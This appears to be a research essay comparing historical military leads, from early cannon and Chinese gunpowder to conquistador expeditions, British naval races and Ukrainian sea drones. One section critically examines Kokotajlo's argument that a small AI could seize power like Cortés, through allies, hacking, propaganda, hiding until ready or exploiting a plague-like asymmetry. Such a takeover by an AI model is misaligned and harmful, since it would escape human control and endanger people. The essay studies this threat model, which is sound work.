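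He found that productivity grew 0.6% a year for French artillery between 1463 and 1785 and 1.4% a year for English artillery between 1382 and 1439. Growth in large sectors of pre-industrial economies rarely exceeded 0.1%, and in Britain as a whole it was between 0.1% and 0.35% during the industrial revolution. At 0.6% a year for 322 years, the cost of a cannon relative to the cost of its inputs falls to about a seventh. Part of the fall came from a switch from bronze to much cheaper cast iron.

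French muskets were an exception, at 0.1%, but that figure leaves out how much they improved. Hoffman estimates that an average French infantryman fired 0.2 successful shots a minute in about 1600 and 2 in about 1750. In 1600 only two in five infantrymen carried a gun, half of the shots misfired, and reloading was slow. By 1750 flintlocks, ramrods and paper cartridges had sped up firing, and the bayonet had made pikemen unnecessary.

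Some of these estimates rest on very few prices, as few as seven for English muskets in one of Hoffman's calculations. The comparison with Asia is less certain. Relative to the price of food, muskets in China cost three to nine times as much as in France and England in the early 1600s. But the comparison uses only two Chinese prices, both from Xu Guangqi, an official who was urging the Ming dynasty to adopt Western arms, and the higher one may be for a special weapon. Hoffman relies more on evidence from trade. Apart from saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder that Europe imported from south Asia, advanced weapons and experts flowed out of western Europe. By one account, 2,000 Portuguese renegades and mercenaries were in India in 1565.

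Hoffman argues that European rulers competed in a tournament, a contest in which the winner takes a large prize and the losers get nothing. Princes grew up wanting glory in war, and the kings of major states bore little personal risk if they lost, so they spent enormous sums where firms in a patent race might have quit. After each war the losers copied the winner's weapons, tactics and organisation, and the next round began from a higher level. This copying erased leads within Europe but widened Europe's lead over everyone else, which helped European states conquer territory overseas.

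Rulers could easily buy weapons and copy drill, but a tax system was much harder to copy because it meant defeating powerful people at home. This is probably why leads in weapons kept disappearing while leads in revenue grew.

Tournaments did not produce steady progress elsewhere. Eighteenth-century India had many wars, but raising and centralising taxes was politically too difficult. Japanese commanders learned to keep up continuous musket fire by rotating ranks about twenty years before Europeans did, but the contest ended when the Tokugawa shoguns defeated all their rivals. A ruler who defeats every rival loses the main reason to improve, which does no harm until a challenger arrives from outside.

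### China's lapsed lead

China is the best-studied example of this risk. Chinese armies had centuries of experience with gunpowder before Europeans had any, and Andrade thinks they kept their advantage until the late 1400s. By then the Ming dynasty had gone decades without many large wars, while European states fought almost constantly. To explain the gap that opened, Andrade uses "challenge and response", the idea that armies improve when they have to.

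The gap then closed. Ming forces captured Portuguese cannon in sea battles in 1521 and 1522 and began making copies within a few years. Andrade, in a passage quoted by Bookish Asia, writes that they adopted Japanese and Portuguese muskets in the mid-1500s and adopted advanced Western artillery in the 1600s, and that some Chinese artillery became better than Europe's. He calls the years from about 1550 to 1700 an age of parity. Chinese forces drove the Dutch from their main fort on Taiwan in 1662 and the Russians from the Amur valley in the 1680s. They greatly outnumbered the garrison both times, yet the Dutch fort, which had bastions, held out for nine months.

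Copied weapons also reached the Ming's enemies. In 1633 a mutinous officer named Kong Youde defected to the Manchus, bringing Western-style cannon and men trained to use them. The Manchus took Beijing in 1644.

Hoffman is less impressed by China's recovery than Andrade is. He thinks that Chinese weapons and tactics had fallen behind by the late seventeenth century, if not earlier, and notes that both Ming and Qing emperors asked Jesuit missionaries for help with their guns. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they seem. The Jesuits knew about cannon from books, and Chinese craftsmen, who were at least as skilled as European ones, did the casting. Xu wanted to get European designs and make the guns in China. A country that uses this fast-follower strategy can fight its rivals on roughly equal terms while depending on them for new ideas, as long as it keeps looking for those ideas.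 Andrade dates China's fall far behind, which he calls the Great Military Divergence, from the mid-eighteenth century.

Peace was one reason China neglected guns. Another was that its most dangerous enemies were usually mounted nomads from the north, against whom, Hoffman argues, early firearms were of little use. Spending less on cannon therefore made sense, but it turned out badly when the enemy changed.

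### Was there a military revolution?

Historians often call these changes "the military revolution", a phrase that goes back to a lecture by Michael Roberts, published in 1956. The full theory is that gunpowder weapons led to new tactics, which required new armies, which required stronger states, which then dominated the world.

Jeremy Black, a military historian who has long opposed this theory, criticizes it again as editor of *Global Military Transformations* (Black, 2023). He complains that its supporters often argue by assertion and leave out qualifications. He also thinks they assume that armies everywhere were modernizing along the same path, with Europe ahead. In his view there was no common path, and many non-European military traditions were strong in their own right. In the same book Stephen Morillo, a historian of medieval warfare, doubts that the idea of a military revolution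 is useful at all. Historians disagree about how large the effects must be, and how fast they must come, for a change to count as a revolution.

The slow pace of change is a problem for the theory. The richer side began to win more often in 1650, almost two hundred years after the fall of Constantinople. The theory's causal chain also fails outside Europe. China had gunpowder for centuries without Europe's kind of fiscal state, and gunpowder weapons had only a limited effect on Indian warfare until the late eighteenth century, partly because Indian armies relied on fast-moving cavalry.

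Most of this criticism leaves the narrower claims about cannon, forts and revenue intact, because they don't depend on a single revolution. But it refutes the assumption that Europe's sequence, in which the richest states eventually gained the advantage in war, would have occurred anywhere that had guns.

### The five case questions

The period contains three contests with different outcomes. In the first column, the incumbents are the kings and sultans who owned siege guns, and the challengers are the towns and lords who relied on walls for defense. The incumbent is the richer state in the second column and China in the third.

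| Question | Siege guns against strongholds | Richer against poorer European states | China and western Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| How big was the lead? | About 10 to 1 in men at Constantinople | From slight to 20 to 1 in revenue | Several centuries of experience with gunpowder |
| What did the challenger bring? | Low earthen forts with bastions | Forts, allies and, in the Dutch case, reliable pay | Lighter, longer guns that fired iron balls |
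| How fast could others copy it? | Within a few decades, if they could pay | Weapons and drill quickly, tax systems slowly or never | Individual guns within years, later artillery over decades |
| Did the incumbent have time to respond? | Yes, by bringing bigger armies and digging trenches | Usually, because sieges were slow | Yes, because Europe's main armies were far away |
| Did the lead grow, hold or shrink? | Grew until about 1500, then shrank | Gave no clear advantage before 1650, then tended to grow | Gone by about 1500, near parity from 1550 to 1700, far behind later |

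## Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque against larger powers

European rulers who fell behind in weapons usually had time to catch up, but in the early sixteenth century some overseas powers much larger than their European attackers had almost none. Spanish expeditions of a few hundred men brought down the Aztec and Inca empires, and the Portuguese governor Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the richest ports around the Indian Ocean with about a thousand soldiers at a time. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that an AI with few resources could do something similar. Kokotajlo isn't a historian and first worked from Wikipedia. Most of his basic facts agree with what historians write, but his explanation of them is more doubtful.

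### Mexico, 1519–1521

Hernán Cortés sailed from Cuba to Mexico in 1519, exceeded his orders, and destroyed his ships so that his men couldn't turn back. Wilson (2024), in *Cultures in Contact*, writes that about 600 soldiers marched inland with him, along with many indigenous people who came as allies or were forced to come. The Spaniards had horses, steel swords, crossbows and a few guns. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had perhaps 200,000.

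In September they reached Tlaxcala, a state that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcaltecs fought the Spaniards, then joined them. As the archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the Tlaxcaltecs contributed tens of thousands of experienced warriors, local knowledge, food and a safe base.

Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for some months. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a force about twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés left part of his army in the capital, defeated the newcomers on the coast and persuaded most of them to join him. While he was away, his men massacred unarmed Aztec nobles, and the city rose against them. The Spaniards tried to slip out of the city on the night of 30 June. According to lecture notes from the University of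 Warwick, Aztec warriors killed half of them and thousands of their allies.

The Aztecs, the incumbent power, won the first round of fighting. Cortés recovered in Tlaxcala and returned to Tenochtitlan in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon and 13 boats. Kokotajlo puts his indigenous allies at 80,000 to 200,000 and the defenders at 80,000 to 300,000. The city fell on 13 August.

### Peru, 1532–1572

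Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he entered the Inca empire, which was larger than the Aztec one. An epidemic had recently swept through it, and two brothers had just fought a civil war over the throne. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro, who ambushed him, killed his attendants and took him hostage. Pizarro then issued orders through his captive for months before killing him and taking the capital, Cuzco, with the help of local factions.

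Subduing the empire took the Spaniards much longer than removing its ruler. Manco Inca, whom they had installed as a puppet, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves. They didn't gain complete control until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

### The Indian Ocean, 1509–1515

Albuquerque wanted to control the Indian Ocean's trade by holding the ports it depended on. *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (de Jesus, 2021) dates his conquests to 1510 for Goa, 1511 for Melaka and 1515 for Hormuz. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque completed this plan by 1513, but that was the year he failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea. *Arms and the Asian* (Subrahmanyam and Parker, 2008) points out that Muslim merchants from Kerala kept trading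 with the Red Sea in defiance of the Portuguese.

The old chronicles also exaggerate the odds. Portuguese chroniclers wrote that about 100 of their countrymen held off 80,000 attackers at Cochin in 1504. De Jesus gives a more realistic figure of at most 5,000 attackers, against about 130 Portuguese and a small local army. The defenders also fought among rivers and swamps, where the attackers could reach them only through narrow openings. Lanchester's linear law applies in those conditions, so numbers count for less.

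### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo thinks technology is only part of the explanation. He imagines Cortés giving his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and going home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spaniards did. He suggests they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic skill that the Europeans had gained from experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for about a century.

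He concludes that a small force can sometimes take over a large region quickly despite having a tiny share of the resources, only somewhat better technology and cunning, little initial knowledge of the place, and quarrels within its own ranks. By analogy, an AI might need only better software for drones, hacking, intelligence and propaganda to take over, without swarms of tiny robots or irresistible powers of persuasion. He also suggests that the fight might be among humans rather than between humans and machines. One faction, advised by an AI, could defeat the others and find at the end that the AI was in charge.

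### Disease

Several readers objected that epidemics were the main cause of the Spanish victories. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, while most Europeans had survived it as children. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* calls the origin of the Mexican epidemic obscure, but Cortés probably didn't bring it on his own ships, because the disease incubates for only one to two weeks. The Warwick notes trace it to the army he brought back from the coast in 1520, which included at least one infected person. After Cuitláhuac, the new emperor, led the city in driving out the Spaniards, smallpox struck the capital and killed him.

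Kokotajlo replies that Cortés had captured an emperor before anyone in Mexico caught smallpox. The epidemic killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and he still had to fight his way into the city against a huge army. Even if disease had killed nine tenths of the population, the Spaniards would have been vastly outnumbered. Most importantly, Kokotajlo argues, disease did not help the Portuguese in Asia. He at one point limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the limit after reading three histories.

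The point about Asia is strong, and Philip Hoffman also makes it in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). He adds that disease can't explain why Europeans, rather than other peoples with the same immunity, were looking for places to conquer. The point about timing is weaker, since Cortés's success before the epidemic ended in a rout. He might have taken a healthy city in 1521, but his record up to then doesn't show that he could.

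An epidemic's effect also goes beyond the number of people it kills. In Mexico, smallpox killed the emperor during the war, and in Peru it probably killed both the emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. It also spared most of the Spaniards, so their relative strength within their own alliance grew as their allies died. Smallpox is a historical example of the asymmetry that worried Christiano, in which only one side is vulnerable to a plague, although the Spaniards didn't plan it and an AI might.

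### Allies

Many historians now reject the idea that a few hundred Spaniards defeated an empire. Carballo cites Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), which lists this idea among its myths. Restall argues that indigenous people were central on both sides and pursued their own political aims, and the *Publishers Weekly* review of the book calls the conquest "in many respects a civil war between natives". Carballo also rejects the opposite myth, that the Tlaxcaltecs were traitors, because they had never belonged to the Aztec empire and were fighting an old enemy.

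By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan, and the two sides were roughly the same size. The battle itself was no great upset, but surprisingly, the Spaniards ended up ruling the rest of the army they had fought alongside.

Kokotajlo accepts that local people did much of the fighting and thinks this makes the precedent more relevant to AI. When a commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, pointed out how much help the Spaniards had, he replied, "So would an AGI." He expected an AI to act as a strategic adviser to one side in a war and to be dominant when the fighting ended.

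This is a good reply, but it changes the claim. A small group that can recruit half of the incumbent's resources has far more than 1%, and whether it can do so depends on the incumbent's politics as well as its own skill. Christiano assumes that the 99% stays on one side, but a majority made up of resentful subjects and old enemies may split, as it did in Mexico.

The allies also misjudged what they were joining. Carballo explains that a dominant city in Mexico taxed the peoples it defeated but mostly let them govern themselves. Tlaxcala's leaders had no reason to expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed. They did better than most, and kept a degree of self-government as an "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century. Kokotajlo thinks later epidemics may have helped the Spaniards betray their allies, and that these epidemics eventually left too few people to resist European settlers.

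### Ports, not empires

Disease played no part in Albuquerque's conquests, and his enemies had guns, though like Cortés and Pizarro he relied on local allies. But he took only coastal towns, and the great inland states survived. Kokotajlo answers that Albuquerque never tried to conquer whole empires, that he won many battles on land, and that Melaka was itself a state, with far more people than he had soldiers.

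De Jesus confirms that Albuquerque could win on land. In 1512, after his ships' guns failed to break a fort near Goa, he sent trained formations of pikemen and gunners into the field and forced the fort's defenders to surrender. More often, the Portuguese were strong only near the water. In 1547 Governor João de Castro landed about 1,800 men to face the sultan of Gujarat, who had about 5,000. The Gujaratis retreated to draw the Portuguese away from their boats. Castro saw the trap and returned to the landing place, where the sultan refused to fight him.

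Any Portuguese lead in guns was small and short-lived. Both sides used them at Goa in 1510, and three years later Albuquerque told his king that Goa's gunmakers were doing better work in iron than Germany's. By 1546 a Portuguese official could identify more than 130 Portuguese cannon that smugglers had sold to the kingdoms around Cochin. The Portuguese held their ports for longer, because ships could bring supplies and reinforcements during a siege and Portuguese governors were good at setting their neighbours against one another.

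J. C. Sharman, a professor of international relations at Cambridge, goes further in *Empires of the Weak* (2019), arguing that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. According to the catalogue of Japan's National Diet Library, he explains their expansion by disease in the Americas, their deference to strong African and Asian states, and supremacy at sea won by default. In an earlier article, *Myths of military revolution* (2018), he stressed their ability to find local allies.

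Subrahmanyam and Parker agree with Sharman about Asia but not about the Americas, where they think steel, horses and guns made the fight deeply unequal. They argue that even a slight military advantage could be decisive against isolated societies, but that the 168 men and 67 horses with which Pizarro destroyed the Inca empire could never have destroyed India's Mughal empire. Guns were probably the least important part of the Spanish advantage. De Jesus quotes the historian John Guilmartin, who judged that the Spaniards could probably have beaten the Incas without gunpowder.

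Kokotajlo's explanation doesn't easily account for the contrast between the Americas and Asia. Spaniards and Portuguese of the same generation, who were presumably about equally cunning, overthrew empires in the Americas but held only coasts in Asia. Asians had steel, horses, guns and immunity to smallpox, and the Aztecs and Incas had none of these, so the contrast can't show which mattered most. De Jesus thinks the comparison has little value because the conditions were so different. Still, the contrast suggests that skill and boldness weren't enough without some large advantage that the other side couldn't match.

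### What the incumbents lacked

**Knowledge of the attacker.** Moctezuma let Cortés into his capital, and Atahualpa went to meet Pizarro. Neither seems to have expected to be kidnapped. The Incas apparently knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico a decade earlier, but Pizarro knew it well. According to Macmillan's textbook *The Conquest of Mexico*, the Aztecs fought for tribute and captives and expected a losing enemy to give in, while the Spaniards aimed to destroy their enemy's ability to fight.

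The Aztecs and Incas had little time to copy what the Spanish had. The Aztec capital fell a little over two years after Cortés landed, and Pizarro captured the Inca emperor at their first meeting. Nobody could breed horses for a cavalry or set up a steel industry in that time. Indian rulers already had guns and foreign experts, so they needed only to improve what they had.

The Aztec and Inca empires each concentrated power in one man and ruled many people who wanted to be rid of him. Capturing the ruler paralysed the central government, and his discontented subjects supplied the Spanish with an army. Less centralised societies were often harder to conquer. The last independent Maya kingdom, for example, held out until 1697.

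In the hopeful AI scenario, the incumbent has aligned systems about as capable as the challenger's, so in weapons it is closer to Gujarat than to the Incas. But it might know much less about its attacker than Gujarat did, because an unaligned AI, unlike the Portuguese fleet, could hide until it was ready.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he picked unusual cases. He had never heard of Albuquerque when he started writing, but he guessed from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a third such story from about the same time, looked for one, and found it. He takes this as a sign of a general pattern, and adds that the conquistadors didn't have many failures for each success. But looking for a third success doesn't show how many attempts failed, and quite a few did.

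- In 1508 a fleet from Egypt and Gujarat defeated the Portuguese off Chaul, in western India, and killed the viceroy's son.
- In 1517 Francisco Hernández de Córdoba landed in Yucatán with about a hundred men. Maya warriors killed about half of them, and he died of his wounds.
- In 1522 a Chinese fleet crushed a Portuguese one.
- In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten on the Mexican coast eight years before, marched into Florida with about 300 men. Only four are known to have come back.
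- In 1539 Hernando de Soto, who had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, landed in Florida with more than 600 men. He died on the march, and about half of the others reached Mexico in 1543 without having conquered anything.

De Soto had more men than Pizarro and had seen Pizarro's methods firsthand, but he found no empire whose ruler he could seize. Calculating a base rate would require a list of all such expeditions, including those that sank or starved before they met anyone, so Kokotajlo's three cases aren't enough. They do show that such takeovers are possible, which was his main point.

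### The five case questions

The incumbents here are the Aztec and Inca empires and the states around the Indian Ocean. The Spaniards and Portuguese are the challengers.

| Question | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| How big was the lead? | Several million people against about 600 soldiers | An even larger empire against 168 soldiers | Large, rich states against about 1,000 soldiers at a time |
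| What did the challenger bring? | Steel, horses, allies and, by accident, smallpox | Steel, horses and a plan to seize the emperor | Warships with heavy guns, and skill at finding allies |
| How fast could others copy it? | Not within the two years of the war | Too slowly to save Cuzco | Guns within a few years, warships much more slowly |
| Did the incumbent have time to respond? | Some, and it won in 1520 | Almost none before the emperor's capture | Yes, especially inland |
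| Did the lead grow, hold or shrink? | Gone by August 1521 | Mostly gone within a few years, and entirely by 1572 | Shrank at sea and held on land |

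## Britain's naval lead, from ironclads to dreadnoughts

Britain had much more time to adapt than the Aztecs and Incas, who fell before they could copy what beat them. It had the world's largest navy for most of the nineteenth century, and twice a new kind of warship threatened to make that navy obsolete. France began building the first, the ironclad La Gloire, in 1858. Britain itself built the second, HMS Dreadnought of 1906, which gave Germany a chance to start almost level. Britain won both races because no war broke out while its lead was thin and because it could outbuild any rival once it knew what to build.

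### A lion among sheep

In the age of sail, strength at sea depended mostly on the number of ships of the line, large wooden warships with long rows of cannon. Britain had about 70 and France about 35. *The Great Race* (Breemer, 2011) describes how Henri-Joseph Paixhans, a French artillery officer, proposed in the 1820s that France build steamships with metal armour and guns that fired explosive shells. He expected Britain to copy them, but thought France would still gain because the new ships would need few experienced sailors, and Britain had far more of those.

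The French navy adopted his guns but postponed the rest of his plan. Steam engines came next and helped France. By 1860 Britain had 58 steam-powered ships of the line to France's 49, according to StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870*. Meanwhile, shells had made wooden ships dangerous to sail in. In 1853 a Russian squadron destroyed a Turkish one at Sinope with almost no losses. Two years later, in the Crimean War, three French floating batteries with four inches of iron armor on their sides took many hits from a Russian fort without serious damage.

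La Gloire was a large seagoing ship that combined steam power, shell guns and armour. She had 36 guns and a wooden hull under iron plates, and she displaced 5,630 tons. Her designer, Dupuy de Lôme, promised that a single ship of this kind among wooden ships would be like a lion in a flock of sheep. After her launch in November 1859, he asked for ten more seagoing ironclads, to be ready within 18 months, and the government approved them in 1860.

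### Following and overtaking

Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for designing British warships, at first played down the French ship. He thought iron sides would make ships unstable in heavy seas and that better guns would soon defeat the armour. He then changed his mind and set out the policy that Britain had in practice been following. Because its navy was so large, he wrote, Britain had no interest in introducing expensive new types of ship until a foreign power built one, and then it had to match that ship without delay. The naval historian Oscar Parkes later called this "to follow and overtake rather than to initiate".

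This fast-follower strategy makes sense for whoever is ahead. James Phinney Baxter, who wrote a classic history of the ironclad, pointed out that a leading navy that introduces a radically new ship risks making its own fleet obsolete and giving its rivals a fresh start. But the leader has to find out early what its rivals are doing, which was easy in this case. A British officer, Lieutenant Colonel Claremont, visited the Toulon yard while La Gloire was under construction and learned what guns she would carry. He also watched the French fire at iron plates from twenty metres. Ordinary iron shot shattered, and steel shot split the plates but didn't go through them.

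Britain replied with HMS Warrior, which entered service in 1861. She displaced over 9,000 tons, carried heavier armament than La Gloire and had an all-iron hull. Her armour was as thick as the French ship's, though it covered only 56% of her hull. Breemer notes that Britain made more than four times as much pig iron as France, which produced 872,000 tonnes in 1858. He also points out that an all-iron La Gloire would have needed only about 2,000 tons, so a shortage of iron can't have held France back. Britain's larger advantage was probably in the means of turning iron into warships, such as shipyards, engine works and money.

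StrategyPage counts the ironclads that each navy had in service:

| Year | France | Britain | British share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 1862 | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| 1863 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 1864 | 5 | 11 | 69% |
| 1866 | 10 | 21 | 68% |
| 1868 | 15 | 27 | 64% |
| 1870 | 16 | 34 | 68% |

StrategyPage is a popular history site, and some of its dates may be off by a year. For example, it lists a British ironclad in service in 1860, before Warrior. But the general course of the race is clear enough. France was ahead for about a year. It laid down ten ironclads in 1861, but its total didn't reach 15 until 1867, so a programme meant to take 18 months took about six years. Britain laid down 18 from 1859 to 1861.

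Britain had about two thirds of the British and French navies' ships of the line under sail. Its share fell to 54% with wooden steamships and to 44% in the first full year of ironclads, but was back to two thirds by 1870. France had hoped to escape a contest of numbers, but numbers became decisive again as soon as Britain had ironclads too. Breemer judges that the balance ended up further against France than before.

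### The gap that nobody used

La Gloire might have been decisive if France had gone to war at the right moment, but it is hard to say when that was. In 1861, when ironclads were rarest, France had one. It might have beaten any wooden ship it met, but it could be in only one place at a time, and Britain had dozens of wooden ships. By 1862 France had five ironclads, but Britain had four. Each copy of a new weapon gives its owner the greatest advantage when very few exist, so a challenger has to choose between attacking early with too few and attacking later against a rival that has its own.

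The British public was frightened anyway. Throughout the 1860s people proposed expensive coastal defences, including a £4.15 million plan to turn London into a fortified camp. After Prussia defeated France on land in 1870, the French government put its army first, cutting the navy's budget by a quarter and the number of ships from 439 to 137.

Britain also kept its lead despite being very slow to copy some of its rivals' advances. In 1872, France began building its first warship to make extensive use of steel. Britain took seven years to follow, and another ten to move fully to steel armour. In the mid-1860s, after a series of accidents, the Royal Navy went back from rear-loading to muzzle-loading guns for about 15 years, while French and German guns improved. It launched its first ship with modern rear-loading guns in open, armoured mountings in 1887, ten years after the French equivalent.

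Britain's trouble was partly a lack of know-how. Most British steelmakers used the Bessemer process, which was cheap but gave uneven results. In 1874 the navy's chief designer visited a French steelworks to find out why its steel was better, and ended up ordering French steel for the Royal Navy. French naval architects also studied theory for four years, whereas most British ones learned on the job as apprentices, which had worked well for wooden ships but was much less useful for iron ones. If Britain had fought France in about 1880, British guns might have been a serious weakness, but by then no responsible British leader expected such a war.

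### HMS Dreadnought

In 1906 Britain broke Walker's rule with HMS Dreadnought, which made every existing battleship obsolete, including those of Britain, which had the most. Earlier battleships carried a few big guns and many smaller ones, while Dreadnought carried ten big guns of the same size. New turbine engines also made it faster than any other battleship. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) puts its firepower at two to three times that of an earlier battleship. The ship cost about £1.8 million.

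Baxter's warning seems to apply exactly, but the decision was less reckless than it looks. Other navies were already considering all-big-gun ships, and the United States had authorised two in 1905. If the old fleet was going to lose its value anyway, Britain did better to go first. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*, the Admiralty worried more about France and Russia than about Germany until well after 1906.

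Germany had the most to gain from a fresh start. Its parliament had authorised 19 battleships in the late 1890s and soon doubled that to 38, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who led the programme, wanted two big ships for every three British ones. He thought this would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea and force Britain to treat it as an equal.

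Tirpitz was badly prepared for the new ships, though. His officers had known since 1903 that designers abroad were considering them, but German yards kept drawing up outdated designs until late 1905. Tirpitz feared that better ships would cost too much and break up the political coalition that paid for his fleet, and he had obstructed German research on turbines.

Gilli and Gilli estimate that Germany needed only three to five years to copy Dreadnought. A British firm set up a turbine factory in Germany, and by 1910–11 German companies with no foreign partner were making turbines that were sometimes better than British ones. The arms maker Krupp could already make six-inch armour about as strong as eight-inch British armour.

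Germany's 1906 naval law, its first to include the new ships, provided for three big ships a year, and a second law in 1908 raised this to four a year for the next four years. *The Naval Race 1906 to 1914*, on the school history site History Learning, lists the dreadnoughts that each side added every year. Its figures seem to leave out battle cruisers, which were as heavily armed but had thinner armour.

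| Year | Added by Britain | Added by Germany | Totals so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 to 0 |
| 1907 | 3 | 0 | 4 to 0 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 6 to 4 |
| 1909 | 2 | 3 | 8 to 7 |
| 1910 | 3 | 1 | 11 to 8 |
| 1911 | 5 | 3 | 16 to 11 |
| 1912 | 3 | 2 | 19 to 13 |

By 1909, Britain and Germany were almost level in dreadnoughts, the ships that counted most. That year Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told his shocked colleagues that Britain needed eight more, and that without them its lead would be only 16 to 13 by 1911. The Liberal government had come to power promising to cut naval spending, but it paid for the ships by raising taxes through the "People's Budget", and accepted the constitutional crisis that followed.

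### Why Germany fell short

When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction, and Germany had 26. Tirpitz had aimed for two thirds of Britain's total, or 30 ships, and fell only four short. But under Lanchester's square law, a side outnumbered 45 to 26 needs ships three times as good to break even. German ships were better in several ways, including their shells and the watertight divisions of their hulls, but they weren't three times as good. At Jutland in 1916, the one big battle between the two fleets, 2.45% of British shots and 2.3% of German shots hit.

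Germany could copy the dreadnought much more easily than it could match Britain's public finances. Political obstacles at home made it hard for German governments to raise new taxes, much as in the divided states in Gennaioli and Voth's study. Germany also faced France on one side and Russia on the other, and it moved money back to the army as a land war became more likely. Britain could put its navy first because it was an island. Clear-headed observers in both countries saw almost at once that Germany would lose the race, although German navy leaders wouldn't admit it.

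Dreadnought therefore had much the same effect as La Gloire. Each made old ships nearly worthless and almost wiped out Britain's lead, and then the side with more shipyards and money pulled ahead. In both cases copying the new ship took roughly three years, and peace lasted longer than that. If the war had started in 1909 instead of 1914, Britain would have had far fewer modern ships to spare, though it would still have had a large stock of older ones.

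The big ships also mattered less than either side expected. Breemer counts 34 battleships and battle cruisers lost in the First World War, only four of them to the guns of similar ships. Mines and torpedoes sank most of the rest.

A group of French officers known as the Jeune École ("young school") had anticipated this in the 1880s, arguing that France should stop building ironclads because one cost as much as 14 torpedo boats. Their leader, Admiral Aube, ordered the experimental submarine Gymnote during his 16 months as navy minister. Thirty years later German submarines came close to cutting off Britain's supplies, and Britain had to build a quite different fleet of small escorts and minesweepers to stop them. Britain had kept its lead in battleships for half a century by matching its rivals ship for ship, but that lead did little against submarines.

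### Which innovations spread

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that how fast rivals copy a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Expensive innovations tend to strengthen countries that are already strong. When an innovation requires a lot of reorganisation, the first country to master it keeps its advantage for longer. Horowitz rates battleships as medium on both counts. According to a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Dreadnought helped newer naval powers such as Germany, because they had no large old fleet to replace.

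Aircraft carriers require both a lot of money and major organisational change. Britain invented the carrier in 1918, but as Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships and saw carriers mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for them. Japan and the United States turned carriers into floating airfields that could strike on their own. Britain had the ships and the money but was unwilling to organise its navy around carriers. Since 1945 most countries have bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to sink carriers, or allied with the United States, rather than try to build their own.

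*Book Review*, in the Yale international studies journal YRIS, makes two good objections. Horowitz defines successful copying so strictly that hardly any country but the United States qualifies, even though France operates a capable carrier. His measure of a military's ability to reorganise is also so vague that one may end up inferring that ability from the result, for example by concluding that a navy was flexible enough to adopt the carrier because it did adopt it.

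Horowitz applied the theory to AI in 2018. If armies mostly adapt commercial AI, he expected it to spread quickly and early leads to be short. If only the richest companies and countries can afford the computing power, he expected their advantage to grow.

Gilli and Gilli think that copying has become much harder since Dreadnought. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and the number of ways parts can interfere with each other grows far faster than the number of parts. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil an aircraft's stealth. Much of the knowledge needed to build such aircraft was never written down and is spread among thousands of engineers, so neither a stolen blueprint nor a single defector can supply it. The United States once needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce a material for its own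 nuclear warheads, because few records survived and most of the experts had retired or left.

Their main example is China, which began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Its economy was growing much faster than Germany's had before 1914, and it had access to foreign companies and a huge cyber-espionage programme. They judged that twenty years later its fighter was still inferior to the American F-22.

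The argument is persuasive about fighters, but it rests on two cases, and the evidence ends in 2018. Britain's trouble with steel also suggests that unwritten knowledge was slowing down copyists long before 1900. In a defensive war, a challenger may not need to copy anything, because cancelling its rival's advantage may be enough. Gilli and Gilli accept that countermeasures can do this, though they add that it doesn't give a country the same abilities.

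### Ukraine's sea drones

Ukraine had almost no navy left soon after Russia invaded in February 2022, and Russia's Black Sea Fleet was free to blockade its coast. Rather than try to build a fleet, Ukraine sank the Russian flagship, the Moskva, with missiles in April 2022, and that autumn began attacking with sea drones, which are small remote-controlled boats that carry explosives. In February and March 2024, by Ukraine's account, sea drones sank three Russian warships: a missile corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship.

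Russia moved most of its major ships from Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, to Novorossiysk, several hundred kilometres further east. Ukrainian grain ships could sail again.

Russia's industry counted for less here than Britain's had against France and Germany. Turkey closed the straits into the Black Sea to the warring sides' warships in 2022, so Russia couldn't send in replacements from its other fleets. Copying the drones was also of limited use, because they are designed to sink large ships and Ukraine had few warships. In August 2025, less than three years after Ukraine's first big attack, Russia said it had sunk a Ukrainian naval vessel with its own sea drone.

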